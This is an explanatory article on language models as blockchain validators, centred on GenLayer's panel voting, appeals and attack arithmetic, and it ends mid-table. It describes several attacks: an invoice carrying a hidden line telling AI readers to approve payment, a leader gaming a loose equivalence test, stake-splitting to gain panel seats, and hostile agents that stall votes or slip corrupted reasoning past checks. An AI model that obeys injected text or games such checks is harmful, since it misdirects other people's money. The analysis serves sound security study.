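# Language models as validators in blockchain and distributed-ledger systems

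## What validators do, and what changes when one is a language model

A blockchain is a ledger, a record of who owns what, that many computers keep in identical copies with no central authority to settle which copy is right. Validators are the computers that check proposed changes and vote on whether to accept them. On most networks, a validator applies a fixed rule, and anyone who applies the same rule to the same data gets the same answer.

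Some newer designs give part of that checking to a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which produces text from patterns it learned in a huge body of writing. An LLM validator is one whose vote depends on such a model's output. A model can deal with questions no fixed rule covers, such as whether a translation is good enough to pay for. But two honest validators may disagree about the same document, all of them may make the same mistake, or someone may manipulate the models into producing a wrong vote.

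### How a ledger accepts a change

Suppose Alice holds 100 coins and wants to pay Bob 30. She writes a transaction, signs it with a cryptographic key that only she has, and sends it to the network. One validator gathers her transaction and others into a block and proposes it to the other validators. Each of them repeats the work from scratch, checking the signature against Alice's account, checking that the account holds at least 30 coins, and computing the new balances. If its result matches the proposal, it votes yes. Once a quorum (the required number of validators) has voted yes, the block becomes final, meaning the protocol will not reverse it.

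The move from balances of 100 and 0 to balances of 70 and 30 is a state transition. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents and blockchains, represents it as a function that takes the current state and a transaction and returns the next state, or nothing if the transaction is invalid. Each input has exactly one output. The same is true of smart contracts, which are programs stored on the ledger that move money when their conditions are met. On Ethereum, the best-known network for such contracts, a transaction gives identical results wherever and whenever a machine executes it (Algithami, 2026, *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*). A validator can therefore check a proposed result by recomputing it, without having to trust the proposer.

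Repeating every computation on every machine is expensive. Networks charge a fee, called gas, for each step, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes that computing on a chain can cost several orders of magnitude more than computing in a cloud data centre. Those prices make it impractical to run a large language model inside a contract. When a model takes part, it runs on a machine outside the ledger, and only its answer is recorded on it.

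To deter misconduct, a proof-of-stake network requires each validator to deposit a sum, called its stake. If the validator breaks the rules, the protocol confiscates some or all of the stake, a penalty called slashing. Slashing works best when the offence leaves proof, such as two votes signed by the same validator for conflicting blocks.

Recomputation is also limited to what the ledger already contains. A contract that insures a flight against delay, for example, cannot look up the arrival time. It needs an oracle, a service that supplies contracts with facts from outside the ledger. In a common design, several oracle nodes fetch the same fact separately, and a program combines their answers, discarding outliers. Allen and colleagues explain that even a perfect oracle of this kind can show that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it rained.

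### The one-third limit

Some validators will crash, and some may lie. Computer scientists call any such failure a Byzantine fault, whether the cause is a broken disk or a bribe. The classical result is that a voting network needs at least 3f + 1 validators to withstand f faulty ones, so fewer than a third may be faulty.

The smallest network that can tolerate a faulty validator has four validators (n = 4, f = 1). The quorum is three votes rather than four, so that the network can continue if the faulty validator never answers. If someone tries to spend the same coins in two conflicting blocks, one paying Bob and the other paying Carol, each block needs three of the four votes, so at least two validators would have to vote for both. Only one validator is faulty, and the other follows the rules and votes once, so the second block never reaches a quorum.

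With three validators the argument collapses. The quorum has to be two, since one may be silent, and two groups of two can overlap in a single validator. If that one is the liar, it votes for Bob's block in front of the first honest validator and for Carol's block in front of the second, and the coins get spent twice. (On proof-of-stake networks the count usually goes by stake and not by heads, so the danger line is a third of the money.)

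Xia and colleagues state the safety condition in one place as ⌈2n/3⌉ + 1 correct validators, which for n = 4 would require all four to be correct. They also give the standard condition, f < n/3, which requires three.

All of this assumes that honest validators with the same input reach the same verdict, and that fewer than a third of validators are faulty. Both assumptions are less secure when the validators are LLMs.

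### When honest validators can disagree

A language model can give different outputs for the same input on different runs or machines, which is called non-determinism. Chat models usually pick each next word with some deliberate randomness. Differences also come from the way hardware rounds numbers, and these have their own remedies ("Gensyn: making a model's verdict reproducible"). A dissenting vote therefore no longer shows that the validator lied or malfunctioned.

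Xia and colleagues call the result the "BFT-AI paradox", where BFT stands for Byzantine fault tolerance. They describe each AI validator with two quantities: ε, the chance that its model gets a case wrong on its own, and δ, the degree to which an adversary can influence it. The number of correct validators is then a random variable, so a designer cannot assume a fixed value for it. For example, all four validators may be right on one transaction and only two on the next.

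The table gives an example with four validators, a yes-or-no question, a quorum of three, and models that are each wrong on one case in ten. Its figures follow from elementary probability.

| Situation | Right answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | No quorum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four honest validators, independent errors | 94.8% | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Three honest with independent errors, one liar | 72.9% | 2.8% | 24.3% |
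| Four honest validators that always err together | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0% |

With ordinary validators the middle row would read 100, 0 and 0, because one liar in four is the most the system can tolerate. With fallible models, the liar already brings the system to that limit, so a single honest mistake stops the vote. Larger committees have the same problem. Among 100 validators the classical bound allows 33 liars, but then all 67 honest ones must be right, and at an error rate of one in ten the chance of that is less than one in a thousand. At the same error rate, a large committee can have two-thirds of its members correct on average only if no more than about 26 per cent are liars, rather than a third. At an error rate of one in three, it can't tolerate any liars.

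"Paradox" seems to me too strong a word for this, because there is no contradiction. Honest mistakes count toward the same small limit on faults that the designers had set with dishonest validators in mind. The overlap argument in the four-validator example still holds, because it requires only that honest validators vote once, even if they vote wrongly. As long as the software around the model keeps the model's first vote instead of rerunning the model and replacing it, the network will not finalise two conflicting records. It may still stall, or finalise a single wrong record that everybody shares.

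The bottom row of the table is the worrying one because it concerns correlated failure, in which validators err together. When errors are independent, a larger committee is less likely to be wrong. With 100 honest validators, each wrong one time in ten, the chance that 34 of them err together is negligible. But if errors always coincide, a committee of 100 copies of one model is exactly as reliable as one copy, though it looks more reliable because every vote is unanimous. Most real committees presumably fall somewhere between these extremes.

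An adversary can produce such correlation on purpose. In prompt injection, a model treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. For example, an invoice might include a line in tiny print telling any AI reader to approve the payment. An attacker has to control a third of the validators or of the stake to corrupt an ordinary network, but may not need to control any LLM validators, because the protocol delivers the same document to every model on the committee.

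Slashing also becomes harder to justify. If honest models can differ, a minority vote doesn't prove fault, so a network that confiscates stake from the minority punishes them for a fault it has only presumed. The penalty gives validators a reason to guess how the others will vote instead of judging the case.

Xia and colleagues set a formal requirement, "validator verifiability", that each validator attach a proof to its vote, and they report that none of the systems they surveyed meets it. The best result they cite for cryptographic proof of a language model's work took just under 15 minutes for one pass through a model of 13 billion parameters, which is small by present standards. Such a proof would show only that the validator ran the model it claimed to run, and the model could still be wrong. Xia and colleagues also look at methods for training a model across many machines when some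 of the machines send false data, but those methods combine numerical updates rather than yes-or-no verdicts on payments.

### Three jobs for a model

Designs differ a good deal in where they put the model, and the risks differ with them.

A validator can use a language model to decide how to vote on a contract's outcome. Say a publisher and a translator lock 500 coins in a contract that pays out if the translation is "faithful and fit to print". Each validator gives the text to its own model and votes according to the model's answer. GenLayer works this way ("GenLayer: validators that vote with different language models"). This is the only use in which the model is part of a validator in the full sense, and the only one in which the arithmetic of the previous pages applies directly to the network's own vote.

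A model can instead supply an outside fact. For example, a prediction market, where people bet on events, might have a contract that pays if a central bank announced a rate rise before that month's growth figures came out. The model reads the news and reports yes or no. Validators apply a fixed rule to the answer, as they would to any other data, so they all agree even when the answer is false. If several models feed the oracle, the question of correlated errors arises again among those models.

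A model can also approve or refuse a transaction before it goes through. ElizaOS, a framework for building AI agents that trade cryptocurrency, has a gate of roughly this kind. *SoK* (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025) describes components of the agent that compute a risk score from a token's performance and market conditions, and block any transaction that falls below a trust threshold the user can set. Much of that may be plain arithmetic rather than a model's judgment. In a purer version, the model alone decides whether money leaves an account, and anyone who wants the money can write to it ("Freysa: a language model guarding funds against persuasion"). There may be no committee to outvote a mistake. Wrongly refusing a transaction means missing a trade, but wrongly approving one is worse because the ledger will not reverse the payment.

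Some schemes replace Bitcoin-style mining (a race to solve computational puzzles) with AI training or inference, and LLMs are also used to help prove or test consensus code. Both differ from using a language model as a validator because the model's judgement doesn't decide whether a transaction is valid.

### Why build this, and why doubt it

The argument for using a language model is that an ordinary smart contract can compare two numbers but cannot interpret a document such as a lease. Allen and colleagues give the example of insurance, where the only fully automated contracts today are of the simplest type, which pay when an agreed event occurs. The French insurer AXA sold flight-delay cover of this type under the name Fizzy but has discontinued it. A contract that could use a language model might weigh the claimant's account of an accident, the police report and the garage's inspection,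 and so cover losses that no single data feed can measure.

The other argument for using a language model is speed, because a model could answer in seconds. Where no clean data source exists, the prediction market Polymarket relies on people to propose answers and on other people to settle disputes. Under the system run by UMA, an oracle project, anyone has 48 hours to challenge a proposed answer, and a challenged answer can go to a vote of everyone who holds UMA's token.

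Those arguments come from a survey that the press has presented as supporting scepticism about crypto. The Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts, a research group that spans Cornell Tech, Yale, Princeton and other universities, published it in June 2026, and the University of Bern (2026) announced it as the work of over two dozen researchers. Two days later, Jones (2026) reported in Gizmodo, in *Crypto Promoters Say Blockchain Is the Future of AI*, that the researchers had found crypto to be of "limited utility" for problems of payments and trust in AI. That overstates the finding. The survey uses the phrase only about whether time-stamped records on a blockchain help to tell AI-generated content from human work. The researchers see promise in using crypto for payments by AI agents, but ask for evidence. Overall, they are cautious but not dismissive, judging that AI and crypto are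 "still in the very early stages of meaningful integration".

The part that bears on language models as judges is more specific, and I think more damaging. Allen and colleagues report a study in which Chainlink Labs, the company that develops the Chainlink oracle network, had OpenAI's GPT-4o resolve 1,660 Polymarket questions. It got 89.3 per cent right, close to the one-in-ten error rate used in the table above. UMA's own bot managed 75 per cent, though many of its errors came from answering before the deadline. Human proposers on UMA's system are right 98.2 per cent of the time. (Ari Juels, who co-edited the survey, is also Chief Scientist at Chainlink Labs. The company would presumably have liked a better number.)

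GPT-4o dates from 2024, and models have improved a great deal since, so the 89.3 per cent figure doesn't show what an LLM can do today. The figures also describe oracles answering alone rather than committees voting, and Allen and colleagues set deliberate manipulation aside when they discuss them. A current model might well match the human proposers on the same questions, but the accuracy figures can't show whether it would still do so if someone with money on the outcome planted false stories for it to read.

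The survey offers only limited support for the obvious fixes. Letting several models debate may lower accuracy, according to research it cites, and models are much worse than people at catching other models' errors. The remaining options are to use models only where little money is at stake, to let humans overrule them, or to have a model abstain when it is unsure and pass the case to a person. Human review sacrifices some of the speed that was the reason for using a model. Abstention also makes it harder for a validator committee to reach a quorum, because a validator that declines to vote, like one that has crashed, doesn't count towards it.

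Recording a model's verdict on a ledger preserves it, even if it is wrong, but does not make it any sounder. Blockchains, in the survey's phrase, "make transactions transparent, not reasoning". An entry saying that a particular model read and approved a claim does not establish that the model produced that answer, or that the answer was sensible.

These accuracy figures come from single systems. According to the table, a committee should do better if its members' errors are independent, but the Chainlink Labs results give some reason to doubt that they would be. GPT-4o answered 99.7 per cent of the sports questions correctly, so its mistakes must have been concentrated in other kinds of question. Allen and colleagues mention questions about the order of events, and one that asked how many times Donald Trump would say "steel mill" at a rally, which meant transcribing a video and counting.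 Questions like these are hard for almost any language model, so the members of a committee are likely to get the same ones wrong.

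## GenLayer: validators that vote with different language models

The publisher and the translator who locked 500 coins in a contract may well disagree about whether the translation is "faithful and fit to print". GenLayer is a blockchain built for disputes like this. GenLayer Labs, formerly YeagerAI, develops it, and a separate GenLayer Foundation in the Cayman Islands helps govern it. Its contracts, which the company calls Intelligent Contracts, are Python programs that can read a web page or query a language model while running.

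The validators' models word their answers differently, so the author of a GenLayer contract writes an equivalence test, a rule for when two different answers count as the same. Only five validators decide each case, to keep costs down, and the network calls in more when somebody objects. The company calls the whole procedure Optimistic Democracy.

### From escrow to final ruling

The contract holds the 500 coins in escrow, so neither party can withdraw them alone. The translator delivers the text and asks for payment, but the publisher replies that the translation is full of mistakes. The case then follows a fixed sequence described in GenLayer's documentation.

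The network draws five validators at random and makes one of them the leader. The leader runs the contract on its own machine. The contract fetches the original and the translation, sends both to the leader's model with the author's instructions, and gets back, for example, a score of 7 out of 10 and a paragraph of reasons. The leader proposes this as the result. The other four validators run the same contract with their own models, compare their results with the leader's, and vote to agree or disagree. They encrypt their votes so that nobody can copy another validator's vote, and reveal them only after the voting.

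If at least three of the five agree, the network accepts the leader's result. According to GenLayer's guide for contract authors, *The Equivalence Principle*, the ledger keeps only the leader's answer. The other four may have reached the same verdict for different reasons, but the publisher won't find those reasons on the ledger unless the contract records them.

An accepted result is provisional for about 30 minutes, during which anyone can appeal. After that the ruling is, in GenLayer's words, "permanent and irreversible". The 30-minute figure appears in CoinDesk's *AI-Powered Court System Is Coming to Crypto With GenLayer*, an interview with co-founder Albert Castellana, and in Forbes' *AI agenti dobivaju vlastiti internetski sud*, a Croatian article from July 2026.

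Sometimes no majority forms; two validators might agree, two disagree and the fifth run out of time. *Basic Concepts of GenLayer Fee Distribution*, a set of notes that accompanies a simulator of the network's fees, calls such a vote "undetermined". When a majority rejects the leader's answer, the network appoints another leader and tries again. If it still can't get an answer accepted, the contract doesn't change and the 500 coins stay in escrow. This suits the publisher, who already has the translation, much better than it suits the translator. A careful author would give the contract a deadline after which it splits the money or returns it.

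### When two answers count as the same

The simplest equivalence test requires an exact match. It suits facts that have only one correct form, such as a balance on another blockchain. A looser test compares only the fields that matter. Two models that read the same football report will explain their answers differently, but they should name the same winner and score. For numbers, the author can allow a margin. GenLayer's guide uses 2 per cent for a price that may change between validators' readings, and one point for a quality score.

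When answers can't be reduced to fields or numbers, the contract's author can write a principle in ordinary language, such as that the outcomes must match but the reasoning may differ. Each validator then asks its model whether its own answer and the leader's satisfy that principle. GenLayer includes a function for this, and another in which the validator doesn't repeat the task and only asks its model whether the leader's answer meets a list of criteria. The second function is a sensible way to check a summary, since two good summaries may have few sentences in common.

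In these last two tests, the comparison itself is a matter of judgement. GenLayer lets each validator's operator rewrite the prompt used for the comparison, and presents this as an advantage because operators can tune the prompt to their own model. But five validators may then apply five versions of a test the parties thought they had agreed on.

A test can easily be too loose. Suppose the contract pays for a score of 6 or more, and the test lets scores differ by one point. The leader's model gives the translation 6, and the other four models give it 5, a failing score. Those four scores are within a point of the leader's, so the validators agree unanimously and the contract pays the translator, even though four of the five models failed the translation. A dishonest leader could do this on purpose by adding a point to the score it expects the others to give.

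GenLayer's guide warns against one version of the mistake. In its sample contract, a score of 0 means rejection, and if either validator gives 0, the other must too, so that the margin cannot turn a rejection into an acceptance. This rule protects only the threshold at 0, so a contract author who sets the pass mark at 6 must protect that threshold as well, most simply by comparing pass or fail and ignoring the score.

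An overly strict test can reject a correct answer. Models often return their answers in JSON, a text format that pairs labels with values, and the order of the labels can vary between validators. One answer might give the verdict before the score and another the reverse, so an exact comparison of the text finds a mismatch even though the content is identical. If three of the five validators vote to disagree for that reason, the panel rejects a correct answer that all five share. A single instruction that sorts the labels fixes this problem. Requiring an exact match on a paragraph of reasons has no such easy fix, because two models will practically never word it the same way.

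If validators check only whether the leader's answer is acceptable, the random choice of leader can decide who gets the money in a close case. A fair-minded validator might accept either verdict if the reasons were sensible, so the same four honest validators could approve "faithful" from one leader or "not faithful" from another. GenLayer says that contracts rarely need this kind of test, and it is probably best avoided for payment disputes.

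### What an appeal involves

Suppose the panel rules for the translator and the publisher wants to appeal. Under GenLayer's *Appeals Process*, the publisher must post a bond, which it may lose. New validators then vote on whether the result should be reconsidered. If they vote yes, a new leader judges the case from scratch, and the old and new validators vote together on that leader's answer.

According to the fee notes, 7 newcomers hold the first vote, and a panel of 11 from both groups holds the second. Another appeal brings in 13 newcomers and then a panel of 23. *GenLayer Fee Distribution Simulator* lists the later panels as 47, 95, 191, 383, 767 and 1,000. Since GenLayer allows at most 1,000 active validators, a case appealed to the last round would go before the entire network.

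Sources differ on who may appeal in GenLayer. According to its overview, anyone can, and Forbes reports that this includes both people and AI agents, but the fee notes describe the appellant as the leader or another validator. If the notes are right, the publisher would have to rely on a validator on the losing side to appeal on its behalf.

A successful appellant gets back one and a half times the bond, and an unsuccessful one loses all of it. An outsider with no other stake in the case should therefore appeal only if the chance of winning is better than two in three. The publisher also stands to win the disputed amount, so it can reasonably appeal at lower odds. With 500 coins in dispute and a bond of 100 (an invented figure, since the appeals page names no amount), it gains 550 coins by winning and loses 100 by losing, so an appeal is worthwhile if the chance of winning is above about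 15 per cent. If only 5 coins were in dispute and the bond were still 100, the publisher would need a chance of about 65 per cent, almost as high as the outsider's. Somebody also has to pay for the extra computation, or the appeal may not go ahead.

Validators earn fees for voting with the majority. The leader gets one fee for leading and another for voting, the other validators in the majority get one fee each, and those in the minority lose part of theirs. CoinDesk concludes that this rewards validators for siding with the majority rather than for being correct (see "Bittensor: paying validators for agreement").

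To take part, a validator must deposit at least 42,000 GEN, the network's own token. That deposit is fairly safe. GenLayer lists slashing for missed deadlines, and the fee notes add violations that leave proof, such as cryptographic failures. The staking rules also mention support for "fraudulent transactions", but don't explain how anyone would establish that. A vote that is merely wrong costs a fee. This spares honest validators whose models disagree, but it also makes corruption cheap to attempt, because under the fee notes, attackers whose false ruling is overturned pay a penalty out of their fees and keep their deposit.

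### How often an attacker would control a panel

When every validator votes on every transaction, an attacker with less than a third of the votes can't force a false result through. That guarantee doesn't hold when a random panel votes instead. Suppose an attacker holds a third of the stake, each of five independent draws has a one-in-three chance of picking one of its validators, and everyone else votes correctly. The draws have 3⁵ = 243 equally likely outcomes. The attacker gets exactly three seats in 40 of them, four in 10, and all five in one. It therefore has a majority in 51 of the 243 outcomes, or 21.0 per cent.

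The same calculation for other panels and other attackers gives these chances of a majority:

| Attacker's share of the draws | Panel of 5 | Panel of 11 | Panel of 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.9% | 0.03% | under 0.001% |
| One third | 21.0% | 12.2% | 4.8% |
| One half | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Castellana told CoinDesk that an attacker would need between 33 and 50 per cent of the network. That is roughly true of the largest panels, but every case goes first to a panel of five. If the network made 20,000 decisions a day, the lower of the figures Castellana gave Forbes, an attacker with a tenth of the draws would control about 170 of these panels a day. The attacker couldn't choose which ones, but it could bring many small claims of its own and collect whenever one went to a panel it controlled.

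Mistakes by honest validators further increase the chance of a false result. If an attacker gets a third of the draws on average, and each honest validator independently gets a yes-or-no question wrong one time in ten, 31.7 per cent of five-validator panels will reach a false result. David Riudor, who heads the foundation, claims in DefiLlama's *A conversation with David Riudor, founding member of GenLayer* that the majority decision stays reliable even if some models fail. This is true as long as failing models and attackers together fill fewer than half the seats.

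Appeals help less than the table suggests. The 12.2 per cent figure assumes eleven freshly drawn validators, but the panel that reconsiders a corrupt ruling includes most of the validators who made it. An appeal adds seven validators to the original five, yet the panel has eleven members, so presumably the old leader drops out. If so, and if that leader belonged to the attacker, the false ruling survives 23.5 per cent of first appeals.

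If nobody appeals, the ruling of the five-validator panel is final. An attacker with a third of the draws would win 21.0 per cent of cases if no false rulings were appealed, 13.0 per cent if half of them went to a single appeal, and 4.9 per cent if all of them did. Security therefore depends heavily on somebody noticing a false ruling within half an hour and having the money for a bond.

UMA's oracle also relies on challenges, and people dispute only about 1.5 per cent of its proposed answers, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). That low rate is not worrying, because UMA's human proposers are nearly always right. On GenLayer, a low rate could also mean that the losing party missed the 30-minute deadline. A publisher in a different time zone from the translator could easily sleep through it.

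Validators with a third of the stake do not necessarily get a third of the draws, because each validator's chance of selection grows with the square root of its stake. Four times the stake brings only twice the chance, which GenLayer says prevents the richest holders from dominating. Coins that other people have delegated to a validator count for less than its own.

Square-root weighting limits large holders' influence only if they keep their coins in one validator. Suppose there are 100 honest validators, each with four times the minimum stake, and an attacker with 200 minimum stakes, which is a third of the total. Each honest validator has a weight of 2, for a combined weight of 200. If the attacker puts everything into one validator, its weight is the square root of 200, about 14, and it gets less than 7 per cent of the draws. If the attacker splits the same coins among 200 validators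 of minimum size, their combined weight is 200 and they get half the draws. Larger panels then give no protection, as the bottom row of the table shows.

The trick gains nothing if the honest validators also stake only the minimum, and running 200 machines costs money. But the published staking rules do little to prevent the trick. They forbid validators from sharing an operating address, but one person can create any number of addresses.

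The arithmetic also assumes that honest errors are independent, as does the jury theorem that GenLayer cites in its support ("Semantic Quorum Assurance: choosing validators that fail differently"). Forbes describes a panel whose members each use a different model, but CoinDesk reports that validators are free to choose their models. When CoinDesk asked what would happen if they all chose ChatGPT, Castellana answered that each query starts from a new random seed and so gets a different answer. A new seed changes the wording, and sometimes the verdict in a close case, but five copies of one model still have the same gaps in knowledge.

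### Internet Court

On 10 July 2026 the GenLayer Foundation and 26 other companies launched Internet Court (The Sociable, *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes*, 2026). It is an open standard for deals between AI agents, programs that buy and negotiate on someone's behalf. It combines existing protocols for identity, payment and escrow, and sends disputes to GenLayer, to UMA, or to Kleros, a service that pays human jurors. In an example from Forbes, a shop owner's agent orders a logo from a designer's agent, and an image search then suggests that the logo came from somebody else's portfolio.

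That example is still hypothetical. In July the court was in beta testing, and Forbes describes only one user, Collective Memory, a social platform that rewards people for photographs and reports of events as they happen. When someone challenges an image as a possible fake, the panel considers when and where the user took it, related posts and the user's past activity, then decides whether it is authentic.

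Castellana told Forbes that the network handles about 350,000 transactions a day, of which 20,000 to 25,000 are decisions. The company's own count is hard to interpret because it doesn't separate real disputes from test traffic. CoinDesk put the number of validators at 1,000, which is the maximum under the staking rules and may be the design limit rather than the number running at the time.

Castellana says that a dispute over $10,000 might cost a few cents to resolve. That seems plausible for five short queries to cheap models, though a long file of evidence would cost more to process, and an appeal multiplies the number of models that read it. He told CoinDesk that an average transaction takes roughly 100 seconds. With the appeal window included, a party can have a final ruling in a little over half an hour. The Sociable quotes an average of 344 days for civil disputes in the United States.

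ENTER.CO's *Crean la "Internet Court" para resolver disputas entre agentes de IA* reports that the foundation expected to open its main network in the fourth quarter of 2026. Castellana had earlier told CoinDesk that the project would go live by the end of the year, apparently meaning 2025. Forbes reports that the public version will come with a token and let anyone become a validator. Only then will an outsider be able to buy seats on the panels, so the test network's decisions, however many, don't show how well the system would resist someone who could profit from corrupting it.

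Neither GenLayer's documentation on consensus and appeals nor the press coverage of Internet Court gives any figure for how often the panels are right. The nearest evidence comes from *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026), which compared the answers of language models with web access to the final votes of UMA's token holders on disputed Polymarket questions. The two agreed 89.58 per cent of the time.

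ENTER.CO reported this as the share of cases that the models got right, but it measures how often they agreed with a human vote. The voters may have been wrong in some cases, whether or not the models agreed with them. Wen and colleagues also didn't test GenLayer's panels. Still, courts get contested questions, and on those the models disagreed with the human voters about one time in ten. GenLayer could test its panels on old disputes with known answers, without access to later news coverage, and publish the score. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle, since the company already claims to make more than 20,000 decisions a day.

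### After a wrong final ruling

If the panel wrongly pays the translator and the publisher misses the appeal window, the ruling is final under GenLayer's rules, and no official has the job of reopening it. The same is true if the mistake survives every appeal.

The publisher can still ask for the money back or sue. A judge can't alter the ledger but can order the translator to repay 500 coins. The publisher would need to know who the translator is and where to find them, and when the parties are AI agents, neither may be clear. Castellana told CoinDesk that agents need a system like his because "they don't go to jail. You don't know where they are." That is a fair argument for settling such disputes without a court, but it also means a court won't be much help when the settlement is wrong.

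A contract's author could build in some protection by having the contract hold the money for a week after the ruling, or by requiring a named person to approve any payment above a certain size. Either safeguard would reduce the speed and independence that make GenLayer attractive.

The founders limit their claims. Castellana told Forbes that they are not trying to compete with the justice system, but to offer an alternative where hiring a lawyer isn't worth the cost. Riudor says the technology is most useful for smaller transactions. This makes sense for a company with a thousand disputes over 10 coins each, which can treat wrong rulings as a cost of doing business, much as shops treat theft. But Castellana's own example of a suitable case is worth $10,000, and losing that much to a wrong ruling by a panel of five would be serious for most individuals.

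GenLayer also aims beyond small claims, listing prediction markets and the governance of online communities among its typical uses. Castellana told Forbes that some of the largest prediction markets are already assessing the system while they wait for the full launch. Wen and colleagues found that trading volume in disputed events on Polymarket alone has reached $972 million. With so much money depending on verdicts, someone could find it worthwhile to buy a few hundred validators.

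ENTER.CO suggests human review for complex cases. Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, plans a similar system for its Arc network. In an interview reported in EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes* (2026), its chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, said AI jurors and human arbitrators would together decide whether to release payment for disputed work. He did not describe the system as live, so it is not yet known how many of the models' mistakes the arbitrators would catch, or how much they would add to a cost of a few cents.

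## Experiments in which language-model agents try to reach consensus

GenLayer's validators consult their models separately, and ordinary software counts the votes. In other researchers' experiments, the models read one another's answers first or settle on a common answer by themselves. These experiments involve small groups and no real money, but the researchers report how often the groups failed, which GenLayer's documentation does not.

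A safety failure occurs when a group agrees on something it shouldn't, such as paying for a translation that most honest validators rejected. A liveness failure occurs when the group never reaches agreement, which leaves the money in escrow. On a ledger, a liveness failure is usually less harmful, because a delayed payment can still go through.

### Agreeing on a number

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested groups of models on a very simple task. Each agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50. In every round it sends the others a number and a short justification, reads what they sent, and votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two-thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. It succeeds only if all the honest agents then hold the same number and one of them started with it. The agents have no reason to prefer one number to another.

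If all the agents are honest, a programmer could get them to agree in two rounds by having them announce their starting numbers and then all adopt the lowest. Instead of this rule, the prompts contain instructions to look at what most of the other agents propose and to help the group converge. These instructions are little use at the start, when nearly all the numbers differ.

Berdoz and colleagues used two small open models from Alibaba, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. They ran 600 games with groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents, none of them hostile, and only 41.6 per cent of the games succeeded.

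| Games without hostile agents | Success | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, all groups | 15.8% | 12–20% |
| Qwen3-14B, all groups | 67.4% | 62–72% |
| Qwen3-14B, warned that hostile agents may exist | 59.1% | 51–67% |
| Qwen3-14B, told that there are none | 75.4% | 68–82% |
| Groups of 4, both models | 46.6% | 40–54% |
| Groups of 16, both models | 33.3% | 27–40% |

The intervals show how far each percentage might be from the true rate, given the limited number of games. They assume that the 600 games divide evenly among the twelve combinations of model, group size and prompt. (Berdoz and colleagues also give a figure of 25 games per combination, which would make only 300 in all and widen the intervals by about 40 per cent.)

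The warning about hostile agents cut the larger model's success rate by 16 points and doubled the time it took to agree, even though no hostile agents were present. Berdoz and colleagues describe the other prompt as one that omits any mention of hostile agents, but the prompt they print tells the agents that everyone is honest and adds "trust them!" The experiment therefore compares a warning with a reassurance, and the gap might be smaller if the second prompt left the subject out. A public blockchain couldn't truthfully offer its validators that reassurance.

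### What one hostile agent did

Berdoz and colleagues grouped eight honest Qwen3-14B agents with one to four hostile ones and ran 25 games in each setting. They report that even a single hostile agent "collapses consensus success". In at least one setting every game ran out of time, although with only 25 games the true success rate in that setting could be as high as 13 per cent.

Nearly all the failures were of liveness, meaning that the groups stalled. They rarely stopped on a bad number or while the honest agents still disagreed.

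A single hostile agent can't cause a stall by its vote alone. In a group of nine, six votes end the game, and eight of the agents are honest. If the game runs out of time, at least three honest agents must have been voting to continue, either because the group hadn't converged or because they didn't recognise that it had. With four hostile agents among twelve, ending the game takes eight votes and there are only eight honest agents, so one honest agent voting to continue can keep the game going. Four hostile agents also exceed the classical limit, which is three faulty agents in a group of twelve.

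Contradictory instructions may be partly responsible. In the prompt that warns of hostile agents, one line states that all agents must propose the same value to win, but a later line states that only the honest ones must. An agent that followed the first line literally would wait for a hostile agent to agree, even though the hostile agent does not intend to.

The hostile agents in the experiment had instructions to prevent agreement, not to steer the group towards a particular number, so I don't think the results show that groups of language models are slow but safe. These agents won if the deadline passed, and their prompt described voting to continue as "usually best". A translator with a bad translation would want to steer the group towards a particular outcome, since a stalled vote pays nothing. The hostile agents also had to send everyone the same message, so they couldn't tell different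 honest agents different things.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, later found the same weakness in a wider range of settings. They had language models play a similar game, both in networks where every agent hears every other and in networks with fewer links. The agents failed to agree in cases where classical theory guarantees that some algorithm would succeed, and neither changing the randomness of the models' output nor allowing more rounds fixed this. Wrapping the agents in classical filters, which typically discard extreme proposals before an agent considers the rest, did help. How much the filters helped depended on how robust the network's layout already was.

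*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025), by contrast, reports that language-model agents were more reliable than traditional ones across many network layouts, and credits their ability to reflect and to tell good answers from bad. That ability helps when some answers are better than others, but in the number game no answer is better than another. The study also proposes giving more weight to more confident agents. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) objects that this relies on self-reported confidence, which a hostile agent could exaggerate.

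### When honest answers vary more than hostile ones

A validator usually gives reasons with its verdict, and a cautious designer might want validators to agree on the reasons too. Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, built a protocol to find out whether software can check for that agreement. Ten agents, two of them hostile, read evidence about a claim on climate change. Each returned a verdict (supported, refuted or insufficient evidence) and a written rationale. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

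The protocol compares rationales using an encoder, a program that turns each text into a direction in a space of many dimensions. Texts with similar meanings should have similar directions, so the protocol uses the angle between two directions to measure how much the texts differ. It accepts rationales whose directions lie within about 37 degrees of a common centre.

The hostile agents in the main test voted with the honest majority and corrupted only the reasoning. Some quietly widened or narrowed a claim, for instance by changing its time span. Others replaced the reasoning with an argument that the evidence didn't support. Forty such attacks cost 1.4 cents to generate. In all ten test rounds, the protocol certified a record that contained corrupted reasoning.

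This happens because honest and hostile rationales overlap in their angle from the honest centre. Half of the honest rationales lay within 30 degrees of it, but one in ten was more than 57 degrees away. The typical hostile rationale was 33 to 49 degrees away, depending on the kind of attack. A limit that keeps nine-tenths of the honest rationales therefore also admits the typical hostile one, and tightening it enough to exclude the attacks would reject many honest rationales. Changing "some" to "all" can make a true statement false and still shift the text less than a difference in style between two honest agents.

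Xu and colleagues then kept the model and the evidence the same but varied the form of the answer. One version asked for free prose, another for fixed fields such as a quantity and a direction of change, and a third for at most six words in reply to a question about the evidence. The table shows their results converted to degrees from the honest centre.

| Form of answer | Half of honest answers within | Nine-tenths of honest answers within | Typical hostile answer at |
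|---|---|---|---|
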